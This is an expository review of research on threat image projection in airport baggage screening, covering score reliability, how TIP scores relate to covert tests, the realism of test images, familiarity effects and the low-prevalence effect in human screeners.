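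The hit rate is still a fair rough guide to skill. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* (2004) compared several measures in bomb-detection tests with 62 people. The correlation between the hit rate and d′, a measure of sensitivity that accounts for false alarms, was between 0.74 and 0.78. That is strong, but ranking screeners by hit rate could still misplace many of them.

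The hold-baggage system could have produced a better measure, because its harmless CTIs gave a real false alarm rate for each person. Hofer and Schwaninger found that these rates varied substantially too, but they calculated reliability only for the hit rate. Part of the correlation of 0.94 may therefore come from lasting differences in how cautious the screeners were. They could have checked this by repeating the calculation with d′.

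### Counting real finds

Cabin systems cannot produce the same measure, because their non-TIP alarms include real finds. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest subtracting the real finds from the non-TIP alarms and adding them to the hits, but this solves only part of the problem.

It is sound to subtract real finds from a screener's non-TIP alarms. If a screener raises 500 non-TIP alarms over 10,000 bags and searches turn up 100 real items, 400 false alarms remain, and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to about 4%. This requires the colleague who searches the bag to record the result, and the airport to decide whether items such as large bottles of water count as finds.

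Adding real finds to the hits creates a new problem, because nobody counts the real items that screeners miss. Two screeners who each find 80% of all threats, real or projected, would each find 160 of 200 test images. Suppose one also finds 10 real prohibited items at a checkpoint where passengers seldom carry them, while the other finds 100 at a busier checkpoint. Adding these finds to both the hits and the number of threats raises the first screener's hit rate to 81% and the second's to 87%, although they are equally good. Basing the hit rate on test images alone would be better, with the record of real finds used only to correct the false alarm rate.

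Even without that record, non-TIP alarm rates are useful for comparing screeners who work on the same lanes. These screeners see a similar mix of passengers, so real finds should make up a similar share of their alarms. If one screener stops four times as many bags as the others, a supervisor can consider that before rewarding a high hit rate.

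## A four-year study of 1.2 million test images

The Swiss studies of 2005 left open whether cabin-baggage scores could ever be consistent enough to judge individual screeners, and did not test whether screeners who score well also find real objects. Twenty years later, Buser and colleagues studied both questions with far more data. They analysed 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. Test objects appeared on 2.9% of cabin bags.

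### How many test images are enough

Buser and colleagues measured consistency with a refined split-half method. They sorted each screener's results by date, grouped them into consecutive pairs, and randomly assigned one result from each pair to each half. The two results in a pair came from about the same time, so a screener who improved over the six months improved equally in both halves. A single random split can give a misleading figure, so they repeated the procedure 10,000 times and took the average.

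They then corrected for the halved number of results with the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. The same formula, rearranged, gives the length needed for a particular reliability:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

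In the first half-year, 93 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.70. For a reliability of 0.80, k is (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.20), or about 1.71, so each screener would need about 159 images. For 0.90, k is about 3.86, so each would need about 359. Buser and colleagues report 357, presumably because they used unrounded figures.

Each additional image raises the reliability by less than the one before. For that half-year, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 40), where n is the number of images. The first 40 images raise the reliability from 0 to 0.50, the next 40 add 0.17, and the 40 after that add 0.08.

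The formula might not have worked for TIP, because psychologists developed the theory behind it mainly for questionnaires and standardised tests. TIP places each object at random in a different passenger's bag, the library changes, and a screener's skill may change too. Buser and colleagues therefore checked the formula by calculating the reliability directly, with 5 to 50 images in each half. The results closely matched the formula's predictions in all eight half-years. Differences between bags evidently average out like other random variation, which removes much of the worry about placing random objects in random bags. The figures for a reliability of 0.90 are less certain, because they lie far beyond the range of this check.

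The number of images needed rose over the four years. The percentages in brackets are the share of screeners who saw too few images in that half-year.

| Half-year | Images for 0.70 | Images for 0.80 | Images for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First (late 2015)** | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| **Third** | 113 (16%) | 193 (23%) | 433 (54%) |
| **Fifth** | 112 (16%) | 191 (21%) | 429 (50%) |
| **Seventh** | 142 (26%) | 243 (46%) | 547 (92%) |
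| **Eighth (early 2019)** | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| **Average of all eight** | 125 (23%) | 214 (34%) | 481 (68%) |

Buser and colleagues conclude that about 100 test images are enough for a reliability of 0.70, but only while the average hit rate is below 90%. Compulsory retraining requires a reliability of 0.80, and in a typical half-year about a third of the screeners did not see enough images for that.

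The last half-year was much worse partly because screeners saw fewer test images. The published totals work out to about 196 images per screener, compared with about 416 in the fifth half-year. The airport said more screeners were spending part of their time in other areas or on machines outside the study.

An airport in this position can wait longer before judging anyone, or test more often. At 196 images per half-year, the average screener would take about ten months to reach the 324 images needed for 0.80. To get there in six months, the airport would have to raise the test rate from 2.9% of bags to about 4.8%, which is above the usual range, and screeners would re-inspect more bags after hits. The airport could also give everyone a separate computer-based test. *Assessment of X-ray image interpretation competency of aviation security screeners* (Steiner-Koller, Bolfing and Schwaninger,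 2009) describes such tests as often more reliable and standardised than TIP, although screeners taking one know they are being tested.

Each pair of results came from about the same time, as in the 2005 hold-baggage study, so scores from successive periods would probably agree less closely than these figures suggest.

### Why the scores became less reliable

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.70 doubled between the first half-year and the last. The error in individual scores shrank, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster. The average hit rate had risen, and Buser and colleagues think a ceiling effect probably narrowed the differences. The same problem probably affected the cabin scores in 2005.

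As a rough illustration, if the average hit rate was 85% in the first half-year and 92% in the last, the published reliabilities would imply that screeners' true hit rates had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points at first and 3.0 at the end. With 100 images per screener, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points at first and 2.7 at the end. The reliability falls from 0.71 to 0.55.

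Such scores are a poor basis for ranking screeners, but they can still show whether someone meets a fixed pass mark. A screener who finds 92% of 200 images probably has a true hit rate between about 88% and 96%, well above a pass mark of, say, 80%. For such decisions, the margin of error in percentage points is more useful than the reliability, and Buser and colleagues recommend it to anyone who cares about the level of a score rather than comparisons between people.

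The study can't show why scores rose, though, and a high score is reassuring only if it reflects skill. Experience, training or better selection may have made the screeners better at finding threats. They may also have become familiar with the objects in the library. Buser (2023) called familiarity "perhaps more likely" in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study. The published article drops this judgement and says the contribution of each cause is unclear.

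The more cautious wording seems right. A screener who worked at the airport for all four years and saw the average of 345 test images per half-year would have seen about 2,760, roughly half from each of the two libraries. That is only about 1.4 showings of each stored image, and in a different bag each time, so screeners probably did not memorise many particular pictures. But each object appeared from four angles, so they would have seen each object five or six times, with immediate feedback. That may be enough to make a distinctive object familiar. (Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice, because the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.)

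An airport could find out by holding back a random part of a new library for a year or two. If screeners then found the held-back objects less often than the ones already in use, the gap would measure how much familiarity had raised their scores. Both sets of objects would be equally difficult on average, so better skill could not explain the gap.

Covert tests, which use real objects, offer only a limited check on whether screeners' skill improved. This airport had only about 300 usable covert tests a year, so the pass rate would have had to change by about 7 percentage points between the first year and the last to stand out clearly from chance. The difficulty of covert tests can also change. *Covert Testing*, a TSA web page from about 2009, describes testers devising harder tests once officers begin to find the old ones consistently. Under that policy, screeners could become more skilled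 without passing more tests.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and to replace more images as it approaches 90%, starting with those that screeners nearly always find. This should restore some of the differences between scores, though it will also lower the average.

### Whether high scorers find real objects

The same airport regularly ran covert tests. It recruited testers and, according to Buser, rotated them so that screeners would not recognise them. Its quality control team chose the objects and where to put them. Afterwards the team discussed the result with the screeners and used the X-ray image to reassess how difficult the test had been.

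Buser and colleagues used only tests of X-ray inspection at cabin-baggage checkpoints, leaving out those in which the tester carried the object on their body. They matched each test with the same screener's TIP results from the six months before and after it. Their statistical model accounted for the difficulty of the test, the kind of object, the checkpoint and the type of X-ray machine, and for many screeners having taken several tests.

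Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to pass covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate multiplied the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 1.46. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests overall. Starting from that average, a hit rate one standard deviation higher corresponds to a pass rate of about 85%, and one standard deviation lower to about 72%. The published standard error implies that the true multiplier is probably between about 1.25 and 1.72, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain.

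The article contains some small inconsistencies. Its table of results gives the multiplier as 1.463, but the text gives 1.481. The number of covert tests is 1,184 in some places and 1,194 in another, and the number of screeners who took them is either 474 or 468. The figures 1,194, 474 and 1.481 all appear in the thesis, so they are probably left over from the earlier version. The article's breakdown of the tests by type of object adds up to 1,483, which is harder to explain. None of this is likely to change the conclusion, since the two versions of the analysis give almost the same result.

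If TIP scores follow a bell curve, the tenth of screeners with the lowest scores would pass about 66% of covert tests, and the tenth with the highest about 88%. The low scorers would therefore miss nearly three times as many real objects as the high scorers, which seems a good enough reason to offer them training. But even if training brought the whole group up to the average, the airport's overall pass rate would rise only from 79% to about 80%, because most missed objects get past the other nine-tenths of the staff. Retraining low scorers therefore can't replace improvements in training or equipment for everyone.

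These estimates also use many TIP results, an average of 826 for each covert test in the thesis version. An airport that used only 125 images per screener would have noisier scores and so a weaker link, with a multiplier of about 1.39.

### Three reasons for caution about the link

First, the study has no false alarm rates, so the link may partly reflect caution rather than skill. A screener who stops bags on slight suspicion will find more projected objects and more real ones. Buser argues in the thesis that this hardly matters for security, since the cautious screener still stops the bomb. That is true, but an airport that pays for unnecessary searches will want to know whether its best scorers are skilled or just cautious.

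The second is that the TIP scores included results from after each covert test, so the study did not strictly test whether TIP can predict future performance. A screener who failed a covert test and then had to discuss it with the quality control team may have been more careful for the next few months. This would have raised the TIP scores of people who failed and made the link look weaker than it was. An analysis using only TIP results from before each covert test would better test whether an airport can spot weak screeners in advance.

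The third is that the team reassessed the difficulty of each covert test when it already knew the result, and may have rated a test as difficult because the screener had failed it. If so, the model would have attributed some of the screeners' own failures to the difficulty of the test, which again would probably make the link with TIP look weaker. Only the lack of false alarm rates clearly counts against TIP as a measure of skill.

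### An earlier study with mixed results

In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found less consistent evidence when they compared TIP scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the correlation was 0.31 in one set of data and absent in another, and Mitroff's team concluded that it was still unclear whether TIP was a valid measure. Their main aim was to find out whether a mobile game could quickly test how well airport officers search for objects. *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*, a later paper that used nearly the same task, reports that officers who did better at the game were more accurate and faster at real checkpoints.

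A correlation of 0.31 is modest but not unusual. Schwaninger wrote in a trade magazine in 2003 that many tests correlate at around 0.30 with real-world behaviour. The 0.31 is also closer to the 2025 result than it looks. For a single covert test, a multiplier of 1.46 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, because whether someone passes one test depends heavily on luck and on how hard that test is. If each screener took ten covert tests and the researchers used the average, the same relationship could produce a correlation of up to about 0.44.

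The strength of the correlation therefore depends a lot on how many covert tests each person takes, and a study with few of them could easily miss a real link. This may be why Mitroff and colleagues found no correlation in their second dataset, but TIP may also work better at some airports than at others. A dull library, poor images or tampering with the settings could break the link. The 2025 study is the stronger evidence because it covers four years and allows for the difficulty of each covert test. Even so, an airport with a different library should not rely on its TIP scores until it has checked them against covert tests.

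### Reading a 90% score

Screeners found a larger share of the projected objects than of the real ones in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who finds 90% of test images to find 90% of real threats.

Part of the gap may come from unrealistic images that are too easy to spot. However, in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found visible flaws in only one image in six, with a small effect on detection. The quality control team may also have chosen harder cases than those the TIP software produces by placing objects at random. And since a covert test counted as a pass only if staff found the object, a poor bag search could have caused a failure even when the screener had correctly suspected the bag.

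For the same reasons, 79% is the pass rate for the tests that the airport's team designed, not the share of real threats that the airport would stop.

TIP scores are more useful for comparisons. Given enough images, they can separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues say they can also show how performance changes over time. Comparisons over time need more care, because familiar images can raise scores over the years.

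Comparisons between working conditions avoid most of this problem, because screeners in both conditions can use the same library in the same period. A library that is somewhat too easy would make scores too high in both conditions, which could hide a difference between them but is less likely to create one. CASRA (2024) describes a study that used 669,168 TIP decisions by 1,706 screeners to compare people working beside the X-ray machine with people working in a separate room. The group in the separate room found more of the test objects but took longer over each bag. CASRA (2025) describes a study of the effects of night shifts that used nearly four million responses from 1,437 screeners.

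### Keeping covert tests

The airport had about a thousand TIP events for every covert test in the analysis. Buser and colleagues still advise against dropping the covert tests to save money, for two reasons.

Screeners could learn a dangerous habit from TIP. When a screener presses the button and the system reports that there is no test object, the bag almost always turns out to be harmless. Screeners who have only encountered bombs through TIP may start to treat that message as an all-clear, when it means that any threat in the bag is real. Frequent covert tests counter this habit by showing screeners that a bag without a test image may still contain something they have to find.

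The other is that TIP tests only the reading of X-ray images, while covert tests also cover the searches of bags and passengers.

Covert tests are also the only independent check on TIP, so an airport needs to run new ones after changing its image library or machines to confirm that TIP results are still linked to covert test results.

### One airport, with older machines

The study covers only cabin baggage at one airport, screened with X-ray machines that produced flat images and did not automatically detect explosives. Its results may not apply to the three-dimensional scanners that airports are now installing, particularly if those scanners highlight suspicious objects for the screener. Buser and colleagues expect test images of whole bags to give more reliable and valid scores, but their data did not include any.

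Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because the data are confidential. Two of the four researchers, Schwaninger and Sterchi, are affiliated with CASRA, which sells training and competency tests for screeners, according to CASRA's *News & Newsletter* page. The article declares no competing interests, and CASRA would not obviously benefit more from a good result for TIP than from a bad one. It would still be worth having researchers with no connection to the screening business repeat the study at several airports before regulators attach heavier consequences to the scores.

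## Do the test images look real?

In *Airport security contradictions*, based on two years of fieldwork at an Italian airport, Bassetti (2018) found that screeners recognised some test images because they looked artificial. A screener who has learned to look for signs of software projection could do well on the test and still miss a real bomb, which would not have those signs.

A test image can look wrong because the software leaves a fault in the picture when it merges the object with the bag. Researchers call this an artefact. The picture can also have no such fault but show a threat where no attacker would put it, which they call an unrealistic scenario.

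### What screeners made of 600 test images

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* began with interviews with nine screeners. The researchers had already worked with screening experts to list the artefacts that could arise when the software chooses an object, positions it and blends it into the picture. The screeners described what they had noticed at work, then went through the list. Five had seen badly positioned objects, though four of the five mentioned this only when asked. The screeners named no artefacts that were missing from the list, but four brought up unrealistic scenarios, which were not on it. All nine said that nothing outside the image gave a test away, so these machines seem free of the timing faults of the 1990s.

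In the main study, 51 other screeners from a European airport rated 600 test images stored by 14 machines there. Half the images came from winter and half from summer, because the contents of bags change with the season. Screeners at the airport normally missed 12% of test images. The researchers raised the share of missed images to 25% in the sample, then weighted the results back to the normal mix. At least 12 screeners rated each image on seven-point scales, and an image counted as flawed if its average rating, rounded to a whole number, was 5 or more.

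| | All test images | Object projected onto a bag | Object projected onto loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artefact** | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| **Unrealistic scenario** | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| **Either or both** | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Buser and colleagues later cited the study as finding artefacts in about a third of the images, but that third includes images whose only fault was an unrealistic scenario. Screeners can't necessarily recognise a test from such a scenario. Passengers who have forgotten they are carrying a prohibited item don't hide it, so some real finds probably look much the same.

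How common flaws were depended most on what the object was placed on. Among the images of bags, flaws were also less common when the bag was fuller. The researchers point out that a flat X-ray image often doesn't show which of two objects lies on top, so a full bag offers more positions that look physically possible.

Screeners at work probably notice fewer flaws than these rates suggest. The raters had just had an hour's lesson on artefacts, knew that every image contained a test, and could make the software outline the object. When first asked whether the object made the image look artificial, before any questions about particular faults, they said yes for only 14% of images. But the raters could report only the flaws they consciously noticed. Few screeners have ever seen a real bomb on the monitor, so they may not know when a projected one looks wrong.

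### Errors in both directions

A test image that is visibly fake is too easy and raises the screener's score. An image can also be too hard, because merging the two pictures has left the threat unrecognisable, and the screener is then marked down for a miss that nobody could have avoided.

Even if these errors cancel out in the average, they can still hide differences between screeners. Suppose that out of 100 test images, everyone finds 10, nobody can find 5, and the other 85 are fair. A screener who finds 80% of the fair images scores 78%, which is close to 80% only by luck. A colleague who finds 60% of them scores 61%. The gap between their scores is 17 points instead of 20, because every screener gets the same result on the 15 unfair images.

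The rating study measured how realistic the images looked, but not whether screeners could find the threats. A follow-up published in 2025 gives some evidence on this, because about 20 screeners searched each of the same 600 images. The miss rate averaged 12% per image with a standard deviation of 21 points, while chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 7. So nearly everyone probably found the threat in most of the images, and most screeners missed it in a few. Some of those few may show difficult but fair threats, which an airport needs to keep, and miss rates alone can't distinguish these from threats that are impossible to find.

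Screeners may also trust the system less when it tells them they missed something they could not have seen. The 2022 researchers expect that screeners would take their scores more seriously, and find them more motivating, if fewer images were unrealistic.

### How much the flaws raise scores

The follow-up was mainly meant to measure how much artefacts make tests easier. Riz à Porta and colleagues gave 83 other screeners a simulated task of 600 images each, a quarter of which contained a threat. They then estimated the effect of artefacts on the miss rate, allowing for how difficult the object and the bag were.

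The study examined two kinds of positioning fault, each present in about one test image in six. One had no measurable effect, but the other made a threat about 6.5 percentage points more likely to be found. Averaged over all test images, the effect is about 1.1 points, so without the fault the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The published margin of error implies a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 points for this average effect.

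Easy settings mattered much more. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. TIP scores at this airport therefore seem to be too high mainly because many tests are easy, and only slightly because some look fake.

The 2025 experiment is better evidence that TIP still serves its purpose than the researchers' 2022 argument that two-thirds of the images look realistic. The harm from flawed images depends on whether the flaws change how screeners search, not just on how many images are flawed. The experiment's participants worked at the airport that the images came from, so they would have brought any habit of looking for artefacts with them, yet the flaws helped them very little. The link between TIP scores and covert test results also suggests that high scorers are good at finding real objects, not just projections.

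Riz à Porta and colleagues add that screeners who relied solely on the helpful fault would find only about one test in six, whereas screeners actually find 88%. This shows that screeners don't rely solely on the fault, but they could search normally and still use flaws to find some of the threats they would otherwise miss.

The experiment may also understate the problem at a checkpoint. Every fourth image contained a threat, so the participants were probably searching harder than they do at work. The researchers think the helpful fault catches the eye before the screener has identified the object, which would help most when someone is not looking carefully.

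A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared projected images only with one another. Screeners may have learned, without realising it, to respond to some subtle quality that all projections share. The comparison would not reveal this, because the images without visible flaws would have that quality too. To find out, researchers would have to compare real threats with projected ones, as the FAA planned to do in 2000, ideally using the same objects in the same bags.

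For now, the researchers are probably right that screeners mostly look for threats. Their case is weakest when screeners' scores are close together. At the airport in the four-year study, the standard deviation of true hit rates may have been only about 3 points by the end. If only some screeners there exploited a flaw, an advantage of a point or two could noticeably change their ranking.

### Familiar objects

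Even a realistic image becomes a poor test if screeners have seen the object too often. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) asked 16 young adults to search X-ray images of bags for knives. In each of four sessions, each person saw 300 bags, 60 of which contained one of the same four knives. The average hit rate rose from 71% in the first session to 80% in the fourth, then fell to 76% in a fifth session with four unfamiliar knives.

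So a little over half of the improvement carried over to new objects, and the rest depended on familiarity with the objects. The false alarm rate stayed at 4% to 5%, so people had not simply become more willing to report a knife. Eye tracking showed that after practice they were no more likely to look at the knife, but were more likely to recognise it when they did.

Each knife appeared about 60 times over the four practice sessions. A screener at the airport in the four-year study would have seen each object only five or six times, so familiarity may matter less there. But there is some evidence of the same effect among working screeners. A University at Buffalo news release, *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005), reports that British aviation security had noticed screeners steadily improving while the same test images repeated, then doing much worse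 once new images replaced them. The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues ran experiments to explain this, and found that detection improved while targets repeated and dropped sharply when new ones of the same kind appeared. The release gives no figures for the British drop, and the new images may also have been harder. McCarley and colleagues avoided that problem by giving half of their participants the two sets of knives in the opposite order.

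If unfamiliar objects lowered the hit rate by 4 points, as in the knife experiment, an airport that replaced 10% of its library each year would see its average fall by only 0.4 points, which it would hardly notice. Gradual renewal makes scores easier to compare from one year to the next, but it also hides how much they depend on familiarity.

The airport could still find out from its own records. In the four-year study, each library of about 1,000 images produced roughly 75,000 results per half-year. A batch of 100 new images would produce about 7,500, enough to measure their average hit rate to within about one percentage point. If that rate rose faster than the rate for older images, familiarity with the new images would be the most likely cause.

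Smith's remedy was to arrange tests so that targets essentially never repeat. A screener who sees 345 tests per half-year would then need about 690 different objects a year, but the airport's two libraries together held only about 500. An airport could get by with fewer objects if it used repeats for practice and scored only a screener's first encounter with each object. But if a tenth of the objects were new each year, an experienced screener would have only about 50 scored tests a year, far fewer than the 200 or so needed for decisions about individuals. An airport that wants fair scores from unfamiliar objects therefore has to replace much more than 10% of its library each year.

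### What better images would cost

The simplest remedy is to review images before screeners see them, as QinetiQ does for British image libraries. But reviewers can't see the final picture that appears at a checkpoint, because the software creates it only when a passenger's bag is in the machine. They can catch faults in the stored object, but in the 2022 study these were so rare that no image had an average rating high enough to count. The common faults came from how the object was positioned in the bag, which happens after the review.

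Airports could instead review the finished images after the test, if their machines store them. Checking every screener's misses would take too long, but someone could check only those of screeners facing retraining. A screener who finds the threat in 75% of 345 images has about 86 misses, and the reviewer could discount any in which the threat is unrecognisable even when outlined. Because this can only raise scores, the airport might need a slightly higher pass mark.

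Airports can also remove images that are too easy. According to CASRA, European requirements set a maximum overall hit rate for a library, and CASRA's software shows which images to remove if a library doesn't meet the criteria. As with the TSA's library, removing images makes scores from different years harder to compare. A high hit rate doesn't show why an image is easy. The image may look fake, the object may be familiar, or well-trained screeners may be good at recognising that kind of threat. Removing images that are easy for the last reason makes the scores more informative but takes away useful practice.

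Better placement of the test items would address the most common flaws. If the software put only one test in five on loose items, about 19% of tests would look unrealistic instead of 34%. To do this, it would have to distinguish bags from trays or estimate how full an image is. Suitable algorithms exist, but the one for estimating fullness would need calibrating for each airport's X-ray images. The software should still put some tests in trays, because otherwise screeners might learn that trays never contain one and inspect them less carefully. Newer machines with several views or three-dimensional images could help the software find physically possible positions. Both realism studies used older single-view images, so their rates may not apply to these machines.

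Where airports can use images of whole bags, experts can remove these flaws in advance. But a library of whole-bag images needs more upkeep than a library of single-object images, because its bags have to suit the season.

Image generators could make new test images cheaper to produce. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) presents a method based on a diffusion model, a type of AI model that creates pictures. The user marks an area of an X-ray image and names an item, and the model paints the item into that area. A further step imitates how other belongings overlap the item.

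The researchers designed this method to produce training data for automatic detectors, not to test people. A detector may learn well from images that would look odd to a screener. An image that looks real to a screener may still show a bomb that could not work, which could teach screeners to look for the wrong thing. An airport would need screeners to rate generated images alongside scans of real objects, and explosives experts to check what the images show. This would take a good deal of expert review, although the researchers say their method requires no extra labour.

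## Rare targets, workload and time on task

Even with realistic images of unfamiliar objects, TIP would still change a screener's job by making threats appear more often. Test images appear on 1% to 4% of bags, while real bombs are in almost none. One purpose of TIP is to keep screeners alert in this way, and how well it works depends on why people miss rare things.

### Why people miss rare targets

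In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Two years later Wolfe's group found it again when people searched simulated X-ray images for guns and knives, with targets in either 50% or 2% of the images.

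When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. The fall in both rates suggests that people mainly shift their response criterion, requiring more evidence before they say yes. If they only became worse at telling weapons from harmless objects, their false alarm rate would stay level or rise. Suppose the 2005 volunteers had a false alarm rate of 20% when targets were common. Under the standard model, a change of criterion that cut their hit rate from 93% to 70% would also cut their false alarm rate to about 4%.

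Professional screeners show the same pattern. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had 71 screeners search simulated cabin bags in two sessions, one with a threat in half the bags and one with a threat in one in eight. Hit rates and false alarm rates were both lower when threats were rarer, but d′ was higher. This would mean that screeners recognised rarer threats better while spending less time on each bag. The researchers found this implausible and attributed the result to the measure. Using dₐ with a slope of 0.65 removes the discrepancy. This proves little by itself, because they estimated the slope from the same data, but the slope is close to the 0.6 that gave Sterchi and colleagues stable results when they told screeners to stop bags more readily.

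The screeners knew how common threats would be in each session, yet their criterion took about 20 minutes to settle. People seem to learn prevalence from experience, so reminding staff that a bomb could come at any moment will probably not help much.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported the effect in 125 newly trained TSA screeners, whom they tested during the final evaluation of their training. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

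Searchers also give up sooner as targets become rarer. They look at fewer objects per image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50%.

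Some misses may be hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses disappear if they can take an answer back. But haste can't explain everything. When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags, people raised more false alarms but did not speed up their frequent "yes" answers, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Still, letting screeners call back the last bag for a few seconds would be an easy precaution.

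### Is 1% to 4% enough?

At the usual rate, TIP still leaves threats rare, so it cannot remove the effect that way. In the experiments above, people missed targets most often in the low-prevalence conditions of 1%, 2% and 5%.

It is better to compare a checkpoint that uses TIP with one that doesn't. American airport security has reported about one gun for every 116,000 screenings, and bombs are far rarer than guns. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a mobile game about airport security and found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency improved detection by the same amount. Going from one threat in 100,000 bags to one in 50 takes 3.3 tenfold increases, and going from there to one in two takes another 1.4. If this relationship held for screeners, a TIP rate of 2% would bring about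 70% of the improvement that a rate of 50% would.

That condition is very uncertain, since the players were members of the public looking at cartoon-like bags. But other evidence also suggests that modest increases in how often threats appear help. In a simulation of video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

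Screeners often find other prohibited things, such as bottles of water. At one airport they sent about one bag in nine for a search. These finds probably don't help them spot bombs, because the tendency to miss rare targets seems to depend on how common each kind of target is. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried to help people find rare targets by adding common ones, but it didn't work.

At the airport in the four-year study, TIP test objects appear on 2.9% of bags. But each library holds about 250 different objects, so any particular object appears on only about one bag in 8,600. Whether TIP makes threats noticeably more common depends on whether screeners form expectations about weapons in general, about bombs, or about the particular objects in the library.

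### Does alertness carry over to real threats?

Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O among similar shapes, with each letter present in 10% of images. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra test trials that always contained a target, and after each one they told the student where it was. They scored only the ordinary trials.

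The improvement depended on which letter the test trials contained. When every test trial showed a T, students found more of the T's in their ordinary trials but no more of the O's. The added trials had made O's rarer, from 15 in 150 images to 15 in 200. When a letter appeared in only a fifth of the test trials, students found slightly more of it in their ordinary trials.

A further experiment with eye tracking suggests why. Without test trials, the 32 students never looked at the target in 17.8% of the images that contained one. With test trials, the figure was 12.5%, mainly because students' eyes went first to shapes resembling the letter they had been tested on most. The share of targets that they looked at but failed to recognise did not fall significantly.

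If screeners respond in the same way, TIP will help them find real threats that resemble the images in its library but do little to help them find new kinds. A library of outdated bombs could even lead them to look at the wrong parts of a bag.

However, T and O are deliberately extreme examples, because they have no features in common. Real bombs of different designs usually share some components, and Becker and colleagues think that varied images of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general. In the 2007 experiments, extra practice helped people find guns and knives other than the ones they had practised on. In the knife-search experiment by McCarley and colleagues, roughly half of the benefit of practice carried over to unfamiliar knives. Some carry-over to real threats therefore seems likely, and a varied, up-to-date library would probably increase it.

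Becker and colleagues also asked whether the test trials help because targets seem more common or because people learn what they missed. With another 81 students, they removed the feedback for about half. Those students still found more of the letter that dominated the test trials, so frequency alone was enough to help with that letter. But only students who received feedback found more of the other letter, perhaps because students who miss a test target don't know it was there unless they get feedback. This supports TIP's existing practice of showing a message after every missed test image.

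The size of these gains would not transfer directly to an airport. In the two-letter experiments, adding the test trials raised the overall share of images with a target from 20% to 40%, whereas TIP raises it from almost zero to a few per cent.

It is also unclear whether the students became better at searching or just more willing to report a target. Becker and colleagues favour the first explanation, since false alarms did not increase. But students hardly ever raised false alarms, because the letters were so easy to identify. In the feedback experiment, the average hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Greater willingness to report a target could alone produce that gain while raising the false alarm rate only from 1% to between 1.5% and 2%, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. An increase that small would make no practical difference to the students, but an airport that screens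 20,000 bags a day would have to search another 100 to 200 of them daily.

Results from outside these laboratories are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. This is good evidence that detection improved, but the airports that adopted TIP may have changed their training at the same time. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases among scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. That is a demanding comparison, because the alternative to a few test cases was a second reader for every scan.

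### Short bursts of frequent targets

Airports could also give screeners a few minutes of practice in which threats are common. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people's answers and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

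The study of new TSA screeners included such a burst. The screeners completed three blocks of images with few threats and no feedback, then one block with threats in half the bags and full feedback, then another with few threats. They did better in the last block than in the first three, and stopped bags more readily. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

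Becker and colleagues compared a burst of 50 trials with 50 test trials scattered through the task, and the two worked about equally well. Scattered tests have the advantage of measuring people while they work, but a burst could be run on a training computer before a shift, without covering part of a passenger's bag or requiring a second look.

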